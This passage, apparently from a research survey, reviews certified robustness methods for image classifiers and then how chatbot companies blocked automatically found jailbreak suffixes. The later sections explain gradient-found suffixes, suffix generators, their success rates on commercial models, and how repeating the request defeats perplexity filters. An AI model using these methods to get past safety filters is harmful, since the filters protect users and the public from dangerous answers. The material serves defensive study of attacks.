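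The second reason is sensitivity. Wong and Kolter's slope, u/(u − l), is a ratio of quantities that both depend on the weights. Each layer builds new ratios from the old ones, so the final bound is a very complicated function of the weights. In a network with three affine layers, two ReLU layers and 100 neurons per layer, the polynomials in that function can have a degree of up to 60,000. IBP bounds stay piecewise linear in the weights of the first layer, which makes them much easier to optimise by gradient descent.

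The comparison covered only five kinds of bound, which differ in several ways at once. A more direct experiment added artificial jumps to IBP while keeping its tightness roughly constant. At one setting, certified accuracy on MNIST fell from 81.8% with the fewest jumps to 57.0% with the most, which is good evidence that jumps can reduce certified accuracy. But when the added looseness was very small, the jumps made no noticeable difference. Removing jumps from the tighter bounds proved difficult. Fixing CROWN's lower line removed one source of jumps but created another, and removing that one made the bounds much looser. None of the modified bounds beat IBP.

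Melis and colleagues cite another explanation, from Mao and colleagues, who showed that IBP training changes the network so that intervals describe it fairly accurately. Training with other bounds doesn't have this effect.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

Most recent methods combine the PGD loss, which is too low, with the IBP loss, which is too high. The simplest is MTL-IBP:

loss = (1 − α) × PGD loss + α × IBP loss.

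SABR instead finds an adversarial image and computes IBP bounds only for a small box around it. TAPS trains the early layers with IBP and the later ones with attacks. None of these losses is guaranteed to cover the true worst case, but the certificates are still valid because a separate verifier checks the trained network against the whole perturbation set.

Melis and colleagues trained networks on small photographs in 200 classes and varied α, the weight given to interval bound propagation (IBP). As they lowered α, clean and robust accuracy both rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the network became too hard to verify.

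The two newest methods also use a teacher network. De Palma's CC-Dist trains a student to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained teacher while keeping the student's intervals narrow. At 2/255, this raised clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT instead trains the student to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities, even when the student's input image is under attack. It reached 65.08% certified accuracy but only 79.21% clean accuracy.

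When Melis and colleagues reran both methods, AD-CERT scored 5.4 points higher than CC-Dist, mostly because CC-Dist scored 59.80%, well below its published result. They suggest that a different teacher may explain the shortfall. AD-CERT's lead over CC-Dist's published result is less than a point, so it isn't clear which method is better.

### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit

A network doesn't need a verifier if its design limits how fast its output can change. A network is 1-Lipschitz if a change to the input never causes a larger change in the output. Under the ℓ2 norm, an input change of length r moves the list of logits by at most r, and the gap between any two logits by at most √2 × r. If the top label's logit exceeds the runner-up's by m, no change shorter than m/√2 can alter the answer, so a lead of 0.6 certifies a radius of about 0.42.

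*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that computing the certificate takes no more computation than running the network once. Designers obtain the limit by making every layer 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never increases the distance between two inputs. A chain of such layers is then 1-Lipschitz too. Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, are one suitable kind of layer. The restriction makes similar images harder to separate, because no layer can move them further apart. Lai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network is built this way.

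Lipschitz networks have begun to benefit from scale. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that 1-Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters, trained on ImageNet, achieved certified accuracy up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks at a radius of 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image of 150,528 numbers, moves each number by only about two-thirds of an 8-bit step. On CIFAR-10, *LipShiFT* (2025) reports that extra images from a diffusion model added about two points to both the clean and the certified accuracy of a Lipschitz vision transformer.

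An ℓ2 certificate is a poor substitute for an ℓ∞ one. To cover an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its radius would have to be √3072 × 8/255, or about 443/255. Lai and colleagues' certified accuracy is already down to 40.4% at 108/255. SortNet, a design from 2022, avoids the problem by limiting how much the output can change under the ℓ∞ norm itself. (Random noise can also produce certificates, mostly for ℓ2 limits, but they hold only with high probability.)

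### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The figures below come from De Palma and from Melis and colleagues. All the networks except SortNet have the same seven-layer convolutional design.

| Method | ℓ∞ limit | Clean | Robust (AutoAttack) | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% (500 images) |
| CC-Dist | 2/255 | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
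| PGD training | 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% (500 images) |
| CC-Dist | 8/255 | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 8/255 | 54.84% | Not given | 40.39% |

SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.39% is far below the robust accuracy record of 73.71% at the same limit. Weak verifiers account for very little of the difference. On the AD-CERT network at 8/255, robust and certified accuracy are less than one point apart, so almost every image the network classifies correctly under AutoAttack is also proven robust. Training the same design with PGD instead of AD-CERT gives about five points more robust accuracy, which is roughly the accuracy lost by making the network verifiable.

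The remaining gap of about 32 points is between a small PGD-trained network and the record holder, a much larger network trained with 300 million synthetic images. Certified training hasn't benefited from size in the same way, because IBP's errors grow with depth and exact verification gets harder as the number of ReLUs increases.

De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255, because SortNet beats them there and his own method barely raised their certified accuracy. However, Jovanović and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Baader and colleagues that networks certifiable with plain intervals can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. An accurate ReLU network with interval certificates at 8/255 may therefore exist, but the proof doesn't give its size or a way to train it.

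## Proving robustness by adding random noise, 2018–2026

Bound-based verifiers track a perturbation through every layer of a network, which gets harder as the network grows. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the label with the most votes. If an attacker changes the image slightly, the distribution of noisy copies still mostly overlaps the original one, so the vote can't change much, regardless of how the network works.

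The network that classifies the noisy copies is the base classifier, f. The noise is Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ for every pixel value, and the smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is largest.

### From differential privacy to an exact radius

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) derived the method from differential privacy, a technique for protecting databases. Differential privacy adds randomness to a calculation so that changing one record barely changes the distribution of results. Lecuyer's team treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records. A small change to the pixels can then shift each label's average score by at most a known amount, so a label with a large enough lead stays ahead. Their system, PixelDP, was the first certified defence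 to run on a network as large as Google's Inception, trained on ImageNet.

PixelDP's guarantee was looser than it needed to be. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change shorter than R in the ℓ2 norm can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B is the probability that it gets the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

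Cohen and colleagues proved this by finding the worst base classifier that fits the probabilities. Suppose f labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and nothing else is known about it. The other 10% could lie anywhere in the cloud. In the worst case, they all lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, which moves the cloud straight towards them. That boundary is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the image. A change of length 0.5 cuts the share of "cat" votes from 90% to 61%, and a change of 0.64 cuts it to 50%. Any other classifier that starts at 90% keeps at least as many "cat" votes.

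After a change of length r, the winner keeps at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) of the votes, and the runner-up gets at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). These bounds are equal at r = R. Since a classifier with that flat boundary can exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone.

### Sampling, abstention and the ceiling

For a neural network, p_A has no practical exact formula, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

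1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the likely winner.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that label.
3. Use the count to compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% probability.
4. If the bound is above one half, output the label and the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

Step 2 needs fresh copies because reusing the first batch would overstate the probability of a label that won partly by luck. Step 4 assumes that the runner-up gets all the remaining probability, which is safe but can give a smaller radius than the theorem allows, or none at all. For example, if σ is 0.5 and the top two labels have 45% and 20%, the theorem gives a radius of 0.18, but the procedure abstains.

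Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all n copies get the same label, the best lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), where α is the allowed failure probability. With α = 0.001, the largest possible radius is about 1.5σ for 100 samples, 3.2σ for 10,000 and 3.8σ for 100,000. Reaching 4σ would take roughly 218,000 samples.

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics processor. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds using 100 noisy copies of the image, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of ordinary test images. Using 10,000 copies reduced this to 1%. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius might still bring the vote close to a tie and force the classifier to abstain. The certificate rules out a wrong answer there, but a system that has to give an answer could still fail.

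### Making the base classifier tolerate noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier f, but the radius is useless if f can't recognise noisy images. The added noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. With σ at 0.5, the noise on an ImageNet picture of 150,528 numbers has an ℓ2 length of about 194, compared with a certified radius of 0.64. Ordinary training images don't contain noise like this, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images.

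In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) put a denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier. This raised the certified accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet network at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%. The figure was 31% when they trained the denoiser without access to the classifier's parameters, using other networks as stand-ins. This version let them apply the method to commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

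The best results came from training the denoiser to preserve the classifier's label as well as, or instead of, the exact pixels. Attackers had broken several earlier defences that cleaned images, but those defences had to remove changes designed by an attacker. This denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added. If it does so badly, the certified radius shrinks but the certificate remains valid.

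Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model already trained to remove Gaussian noise. They matched σ to the corresponding noise level in the diffusion process, rescaled the noisy image and ran the denoiser once. Diffusion models usually take hundreds of small steps, but each step adds some new noise and can add details that weren't in the original image. A single step gave better classification accuracy and took less compute.

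The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. The last column shows the best result at each radius among the other methods Carlini and colleagues list, most of which involved training special base classifiers.

| ℓ2 radius | PixelDP | Training on noise (Cohen) | Custom denoiser (Salman) | Diffusion denoiser (Carlini) | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 49% | 33% | 71.1% | 57.0% |
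| 1.0 | Not given | 37% | 14% | 54.3% | 44.6% |
| 2.0 | Not given | 19% | Not given | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| 3.0 | Not given | 12% | Not given | 13.1% | 23.4% |

A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each. The diffusion method's lead at small radii is impressive, though some of it probably comes from a much larger classifier and extra training data. The method was well behind at radius 3.0. Certifying that far takes heavy noise, and the method's accuracy on clean images fell to 60.0%, from 82.8% in the setting for radius 0.5.

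### The barrier for ℓ∞ certificates

As with Lipschitz networks, an ℓ2 radius of R on an image of d numbers guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For R = 0.64, that is about 2.9/255 on a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 numbers and 0.4/255 on an ImageNet image. The ImageNet figure is less than one step in an 8-bit image file, so the ℓ∞ guarantee is practically worthless there.

Three papers from 2020 showed why other kinds of noise probably can't do better, although researchers had hoped they would. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise drawn independently for each pixel value and a base classifier that adds up all d values. The noise typically moves the sum by σ√d, while an attacker who raises every value by ε moves it by εd. The attacker therefore needs an ε of only about σ/√d to move the sum as far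 as the noise does, whatever the shape of the noise.

For the example above, with σ at 0.5 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, their bound limits the ℓ∞ radius that any independent noise of this kind can certify to about 5.1/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.7/255 on ImageNet. Gaussian noise already achieves more than half of each limit.

Blum, Dick and colleagues dropped the assumption of independence in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020). They proved that any noise that guarantees a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier must grow with the number of pixels, and argued that it eventually obscures the image.

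Cohen and colleagues had noted a year earlier that larger images can tolerate more noise. Going from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels replaces each pixel with a block of 16, and averaging each block cuts the noise by a factor of four. If σ can grow by that factor, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same instead of shrinking. But certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on ImageNet with 90% of the vote would still take a σ of about 9.5 on pixel values from 0 to 1, and Cohen and colleagues' clean accuracy had already dropped to 44% at a σ of 1.

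Greg Yang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that the barrier applies to certificates that use only the probability of a correct answer under noise. Collecting more information about the base classifier might give a larger certified radius. The barrier also doesn't apply to methods such as SortNet that don't rely on noise.

### Choosing the noise for each image

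Ordinary smoothing uses one σ for every image, which is a poor compromise. At a σ of 0.25, no image can be certified at a radius above 0.95 with 100,000 samples, but a larger σ makes the base classifier misclassify images that could have been certified at a small radius with less noise.

Picking the best σ separately for each image seems an obvious improvement, but the theorem assumes the same σ before and after the attack. If the attacker's change can also switch the choice of σ, the certificate may be false. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, deal with this by smoothing the choice as well:

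1. A smoothed classifier chooses σ from a short list, and sampling certifies a radius within which that choice can't change.
2. A second one classifies the image using the chosen σ and certifies its label in the usual way.
3. The final radius is the smaller of the two.

The failure probabilities of the two stages add up, so each stage gets half of the total allowed. This keeps the formal guarantee at the usual confidence level. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 was 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier ways of adapting the noise. Classifying an image takes about 60% more computation than with ordinary smoothing.

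### Faster certificates and weaker guarantees

At 110 seconds per image, certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 hours on one processor. The safest way to reduce this time is to take fewer samples. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that stop sampling once the estimate is stable or use fewer samples for easy images. These methods still compute the radius from real votes, so they can keep the original guarantee if the statistics account for stopping early.

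RRISE takes no samples for a new image. Park and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote's result from the clean image. They then compare its predictions with sampled votes on a separate set of images and choose a safety margin to subtract. If the surrogate predicts 92% and the margin is 4 points, the system computes the radius from 88%. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 points of ordinary sampling, and after about 100,000 images the method had saved as much computation as its preparation required.

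RRISE's formal guarantee is weaker than the sampling guarantee. It holds with high probability for a random image from the same source as the calibration images, whereas the sampling guarantee applies to any image. An attacker's images don't come from that source. The certificate also covers the smoothed classifier, but the surrogate gives the answer. The theorem shows that the smoothed classifier's label is constant around the original image and that the surrogate agrees with it at that image. The surrogate is an ordinary network, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it still agrees after an attacker alters the image.

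*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) approximates the network near the image with a linear function, works out how noise would spread through it, and samples from a simple distribution fitted to the result. The method ran up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. Lin and colleagues say that it preserves formal guarantees, but their confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the fitted distribution. Without a separate bound on the approximation error, the method gives only an estimate of the certified radius.

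One reason to doubt the approximation is that it relies on the noise being small, and smoothing noise isn't. Lin and colleagues also report good certificates for networks that never trained on noise, although such networks usually do badly on noisy images. A linear function fitted at the clean image could easily fail to capture that weakness.

Some systems discard noisy copies that look unreliable and count votes among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that putting those vote shares into the usual formula can produce a false certificate. Suppose a filter keeps 10% of the copies, and 90% of those are labelled "cat". Using the vote share would set p_A to 0.9, but only 9% of all the copies were both kept and labelled "cat". The discarded 90% still matter because an attacker's change can alter which copies the filter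 keeps.

Khilji and colleagues found verified label changes inside the claimed radii of AuditVotes, a publicly released confidence filter. They correct the radii by counting each label's votes as a share of all the copies, including the discarded ones. In the example, the shares become 0.09 and 0.01, which lowers the radius at a σ of 0.5 from 0.64 to 0.25. The correction needs no extra runs of the model. The usual formula is still valid if the set of copies that the filter keeps is convex, meaning that it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its points.

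### What a certificate is worth

A certificate covers only the changes in its perturbation set. One with an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 gives no guarantee against a small rotation, a sticker or any change with a larger ℓ2 norm. It also doesn't cover other kinds of attack, such as a backdoor planted during training. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security.

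An adversarial image can have a certificate too. The certificate guarantees that the classifier's label stays the same within a certain radius of the image, whether or not that label is correct. A classifier that always answers "cat" would get a certificate for every image. Researchers can compare a classifier's answers with the true labels in a test set, but a deployed system doesn't have the true label of the image it receives.

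A certificate can't show that an image's label is right, but it does give a minimum distance that an attacker must have moved the image to change the label. If a submitted image has a certified radius of 0.64, every image within 0.64 of it gets the same label. That would include the original if it were that close, so an attacker who changed the label must have moved the image by at least 0.64.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers, who can skip searching for adversarial images within the certified radius. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This makes sense for a public service, but it matters less when the attacker has the model and can compute the radius, as evaluators usually assume.

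Their more serious point is that certified radii are often too small to rule out changes that people can't see. The usual ℓ∞ limit for testing ImageNet models is 4/255, and a change of that size to every pixel value has an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. The diffusion method's 71.1% certified accuracy is for a radius of 0.5, about a twelfth of that length.

Cullen and colleagues partly accept the case for certificates, which is that incomplete protection is still an improvement and that researchers are developing these methods for technical users who understand the limits. Lecuyer and colleagues suggest acting only on predictions that pass the robustness check. An operator could send the rest to a person. A correctly computed certificate also holds against any new attack within its radius, apart from a small chance of sampling error.

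Cullen and colleagues reply that the word "guarantee" will make users complacent and lead them to neglect other defences. That is plausible, but they give no example of an organisation that certificates misled in this way. Their technical points support a narrower conclusion, that a certificate provides security only if something else keeps the attacker inside the perturbation set. Most image classifiers have no such constraint, because whoever submits the picture can alter it in any way.

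## Blocking known jailbreak strings, 2023–2025

A robustness certificate covers only a defined set of changes to an input, and there is no agreed set for prompts. In 2023, researchers published strings that made several commercial chatbots answer requests they would normally refuse, and the companies blocked those strings. Antivirus programs and spam filters had used similar blocklists for decades, and attackers already knew how to evade them.

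### Malware signatures and spam word lists

An antivirus signature is a sequence of bytes taken from a known malicious program. A scanner looks for that sequence in every file or network message and blocks whatever contains it. This catches every exact copy, takes very little computation and, if the signature is long enough, almost never blocks anything harmless. Spam filters did the same with single words, which work less well because they are much shorter. A filter that blocks "viagra" misses "v1agra" and may discard a pharmacist's order.

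Virus writers responded with programs that change their own bytes. *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (Song, Locasto and colleagues, 2007) studied this technique in shellcode, the code an attacker injects into a running program to take control of it. The attacker encrypts the shellcode with a random key, so every copy has different bytes, and adds a short decoder that decrypts it when the attack runs. The decoder can't be encrypted, so the attacker also varies its instructions. Many tools that automated this carried attack code from a 1996 article, and any scanner could have recognised that code in its original form.

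Song and colleagues generated 10,000 decoders with each of six such tools. Two of the tools left large identical blocks in every decoder, so one signature per tool could catch all of them. Decoders from another tool had only four bytes in common, too few for a usable signature. The repeated blocks differed between tools, so a signature for one tool did not work against another.

Song and colleagues then searched for ten-byte sequences that rewrite nearby code, as a decoder does. After several weeks they had found about two million and were still finding new ones, with byte values spread almost evenly. Decoders are usually 30 to 50 bytes long, and they concluded that covering the 30-byte ones could take on the order of 2²⁴⁰ signatures, or about 10⁷².

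That figure is the number of all possible 30-byte strings, most of which are not decoders. Even two million is a tiny fraction of the 10²⁴ possible ten-byte sequences. The scatter of the working sequences is better evidence than their number, because scattered sequences share very little that a signature could match. But full decoders have to do more than the ten-byte sequences, so they probably vary less.

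Song and colleagues thought signatures still worked in 2007 because defenders had become quick at isolating new attacks and producing signatures for them. They expected this approach to become less useful over time and preferred to model normal traffic and treat everything else with suspicion. They also discuss signatures that describe the vulnerability instead of the attack. For example, if a program fails whenever it receives a name longer than 64 characters, a rule that rejects such names stops every attack on that fault, whatever bytes the attack contains.

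### Suffixes found by computer

People wrote most early chatbot jailbreaks by hand. Zou and colleagues automated the work with gradient-guided token replacement, which repeatedly swaps tokens in a suffix to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Once it has agreed, the model usually goes on to give the harmful answer. The search ran for 500 steps and tested 512 candidates at each step, so finding a single 20-token suffix took 256,000 tests.

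To find suffixes that worked widely, they ran the search on 25 harmful requests and several openly available models at once. They then tried the results on commercial models, using 388 other requests:

| Model | Request alone | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
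| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The PaLM 2 figures somewhat overstate the attack's effectiveness, because the model's answers varied and one harmful answer out of eight counted as a success. The rate on GPT-3.5 may be high because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and attacks transfer well between a model and others trained on its output.

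In his December 2023 talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter, who helped to develop the attack, suggested that the suffixes transfer mainly because all these models learned from much the same text. He compared this with the non-robust features that different image classifiers learn from similar photographs, but called the explanation a hypothesis.

### How the companies responded

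Zou's team told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publishing it, and expected the printed examples to stop working. Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that the companies could block those suffixes, but that the researchers knew of no way to stop all such attacks. Knight (2023) reported in *Wired* that each company blocked the published exploits. Kolter then sent the magazine new strings that worked on ChatGPT and on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and said the researchers had thousands of them.

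The security writer Bruce Schneier drew the same conclusion in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*. He wrote that OpenAI could patch against the string in the published example, but that there were infinitely more. Kolter demonstrated the attack at his December talk, about five months after the disclosure. He pasted a suffix into ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, and got instructions for hot-wiring a car on the first attempt. He said that the attack worked about half the time and that GPT-4 was harder to break.

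Kolter told *Wired* that the attack was something like a buffer overflow, in which an attacker writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. The comparison is a good one, but the chatbot companies were worse off. A programmer can fix an overflow by checking the length of the input, and until then a filter outside the program can apply the same check. Nobody had found an equally simple test for telling suffixes that break a language model from ordinary text, so the companies blocked the examples they had.

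### How many strings a list would need

The open models that Zou's team attacked have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so the number of possible 20-token suffixes is

32,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁰.

If only one in 10⁶⁰ possible suffixes worked, there would still be 10³⁰ working suffixes, and a blocklist with a billion entries would cover one in every 10²¹ of them.

A list can do better if it also blocks near-copies. Suppose each entry covers every suffix that has at least 15 of the same 20 tokens in the same places. The attacker can then choose any five positions and fill them freely, so one entry blocks about

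15,504 × 32,000⁵ ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ suffixes,

where 15,504 is the number of ways to choose five positions out of 20. Covering every possible suffix would still take at least 2 × 10⁶³ entries.

A defender only has to block the suffixes that work, so these sums don't prove that blocking must fail. If nearly all of the working suffixes shared a few features, a short list of patterns might catch them, as a single signature could catch everything from the two careless shellcode tools. Some of the suffixes from Zou's search contain scraps of readable instructions, including one to put "Sure" in the answer, but others have no such structure.

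Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, provide some evidence of how common working suffixes are. The original search keeps only the suffix with the best score, which often fails. The score covers the whole opening phrase, so it can be good even when the model is still likely to start with a word such as "Sorry", after which it usually refuses. Liao and Sun instead tested every candidate from the search. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, this raised the share of 30 requests with at least one working suffix from 20% to 77%. Each request that the attack broke had 12,321 working suffixes on average, roughly one in twenty of those tested. On Vicuna the average was 46,205.

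We can infer little about random strings from those proportions, because the search concentrates on promising areas. Many of the working suffixes are also near-copies of each other. As Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out in *AmpleGCG-Plus*, the candidates at each step differ by a single token. A blocklist that allowed for small changes could therefore block thousands of them with one entry.

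### Generators that produce suffixes in bulk

Liao and Sun used the working suffixes to train a language model, AmpleGCG, to generate new suffixes for a given harmful request. On one graphics processor, it produced 200 suffixes for a request in about four seconds. The original search had taken six hours to find suffixes meant to work for any request, and 122 hours to find suffixes for the 100 test requests one at a time. For 99 of the 100 requests, at least one of AmpleGCG's 200 suffixes worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

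Near-copy matching would be much less effective against this generator. None of its suffixes appeared among the 192,000 from the separate searches. Its suffixes also varied more, with about 70 edits needed on average to turn one into another, compared with 28 for those from the searches.

The high success rates depend on having many attempts. About 11 of the 200 suffixes for each request worked on Llama-2, so roughly 95% of attempts failed. An attacker with a copy of the model can test suffixes in private, but someone attacking a commercial chatbot has to submit them to the provider, which could notice an account that sends dozens of dangerous requests with gibberish attached.

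Grading matters too. When Kumar and colleagues required two automatic judges to agree that an answer was harmful, AmpleGCG's success rate with 200 suffixes fell from 99% to 90%. Their own generator, trained on about a hundred times as many suffixes, reached 95% under the stricter rule. They also tested both generators on commercial models that neither had trained against. The table gives the better of each generator's two results, with and without an added phrase of agreement after the suffix:

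| Model | AmpleGCG, 200 suffixes | AmpleGCG-Plus, 200 suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024 version) | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 6% | 22% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 18% |

Each figure comes from only 50 requests, so differences of a few points mean little. The stronger models clearly resisted better, but OpenAI's blocks on the published suffixes don't seem to have protected GPT-3.5 against new ones. With 200 suffixes and the added phrase, Liao and Sun's generator broke the June 2023 version, which predates the disclosure, on 82% of requests. It broke the January 2024 version, released six months after the disclosure, on 99%.

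Liao and Sun withheld their trained generator because someone could use it to attack many models quickly. Six months later, Kumar and colleagues released theirs, along with the training data. Attackers can now download a program that generates working strings, so they no longer need a list of them.

### Filtering by perplexity

The suffixes do have one obvious property in common, which is that most of them look like gibberish. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

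perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ).

Here n is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold.

Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens with a probability of 1/20 each, followed by a suffix of 20 tokens with a probability of 1/10,000 each. The perplexity of the whole prompt is the square root of 20 × 10,000, or about 447. A filter that blocks prompts with a perplexity above 200 would block this one, as well as prompts with new, similarly improbable suffixes that aren't on any blocklist.

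In 2023, Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2, a small older model, to measure the perplexity of prompts, and found that it was extremely high for those with adversarial suffixes. They also found that false positives were a serious problem. Computer code, tables of figures, misspelt questions and text in a language that was rare in the model's training data can have high perplexity too. A small classifier they trained on both perplexity and prompt length caught most of the attacks and blocked fewer ordinary prompts.

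In 2023, Jain and colleagues proposed perplexity filters as one of several basic defences. Liao and Sun later found that such a filter stopped every suffix from the original search, but only 20% of the attacks from AmpleGCG when those attacks repeated the harmful request several times before the suffix.

Repetition works because perplexity is an average. Four more copies of the request in the example above would add 80 tokens. A language model easily predicts text it has just seen, so each of these tokens might have a probability of 1/1.1. The perplexity of the whole prompt would then fall from 447 to about 8, lower than that of the original request, though the suffix is as strange as before. A filter can avoid this by scoring short stretches of the prompt separately, as Jain and colleagues suggested, but a single line of code or an unusual chemical name can then be enough to block a harmless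 prompt.

Attackers can also write readable prompts. AutoDAN, a 2023 attack that generates them, succeeded 42% of the time against the filter in Liao and Sun's test. Readability seems to weaken automatic attacks, at least in these early versions. AdvPrompter, a generator that tries to keep perplexity low, jailbroke GPT-4o on 4% of requests in Kumar and colleagues' tests, compared with 18% for their own gibberish attack, and some of its suffixes still looked unnatural.

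By 2025, automatic attacks had become much more fluent. Nasr and colleagues tested a defence that adds a protective passage to the prompt, which its designers had tuned against a collection of earlier attacks. An attacking model trained by trial and error got past it 98% of the time. One successful prompt was a request for material for a spy thriller, written in ordinary English that perplexity filters are not designed to block. People had been writing such prompts by hand since ChatGPT was released.

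### Rewriting the prompt

Jain and colleagues also tried changing every prompt before passing it to the model. This exploits the fragility of the suffixes, which are found by tuning 20 exact tokens and may not work if those tokens change slightly.

In paraphrasing, another language model rewords the prompt, usually keeping the request and dropping the gibberish suffix. Jain and colleagues found that this removed most of the suffixes' effect on some models but also worsened answers to ordinary questions. A paraphrase can drop a detail, correct a deliberate misspelling or change code the user wanted to discuss.

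Retokenisation changes the text less than paraphrasing does. It splits words into smaller pieces than usual, so "tutorial" might reach the model as "tut", "or" and "ial". A person sees the same prompt, but the model receives a sequence the attacker didn't test. Retokenisation was less effective than paraphrasing in Jain and colleagues' experiments. Models also handle ordinary text less well when it arrives in unfamiliar pieces.

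Neither method should do much against a jailbreak that works through its meaning, such as a request disguised as fiction, because a good paraphrase preserves that meaning. The paraphrasing model also takes the attacker's text as input, so the attacker can try to manipulate that model too.

### Why known jailbreaks are still worth blocking

The counting argument assumes that the attacker can produce new strings, but many people who want a jailbreak copy an existing one. Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared in online communities between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of the prompts succeeded on about 95% of attempts against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been public for more than 240 days.

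OpenAI could have found that prompt as easily as its users did, and blocking it would have taken almost no effort. A long enough exact match produces practically no false positives, because nobody types several hundred words of a known jailbreak by accident. This is an advantage over perplexity filters. A universal jailbreak is dangerous largely because one skilled person can find it and thousands of others can paste it, and a blocklist blocks those pasted copies.

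However, the benefit might not last long. Shen and colleagues also identified 28 accounts that had kept improving their jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days. Anyone who copies a prompt can also edit it, and changing a few sentences is enough to defeat an exact match. Looser patterns would catch more edited versions, but they would also block people who quote the prompt in a news article or ask how it works.

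The data is from 2023, when most jailbreaks circulated as fixed blocks of text. It can't show how often people still copy jailbreaks now that they can download a jailbreak generator or ask a language model to rewrite an old prompt.

### Limits on filtering by meaning

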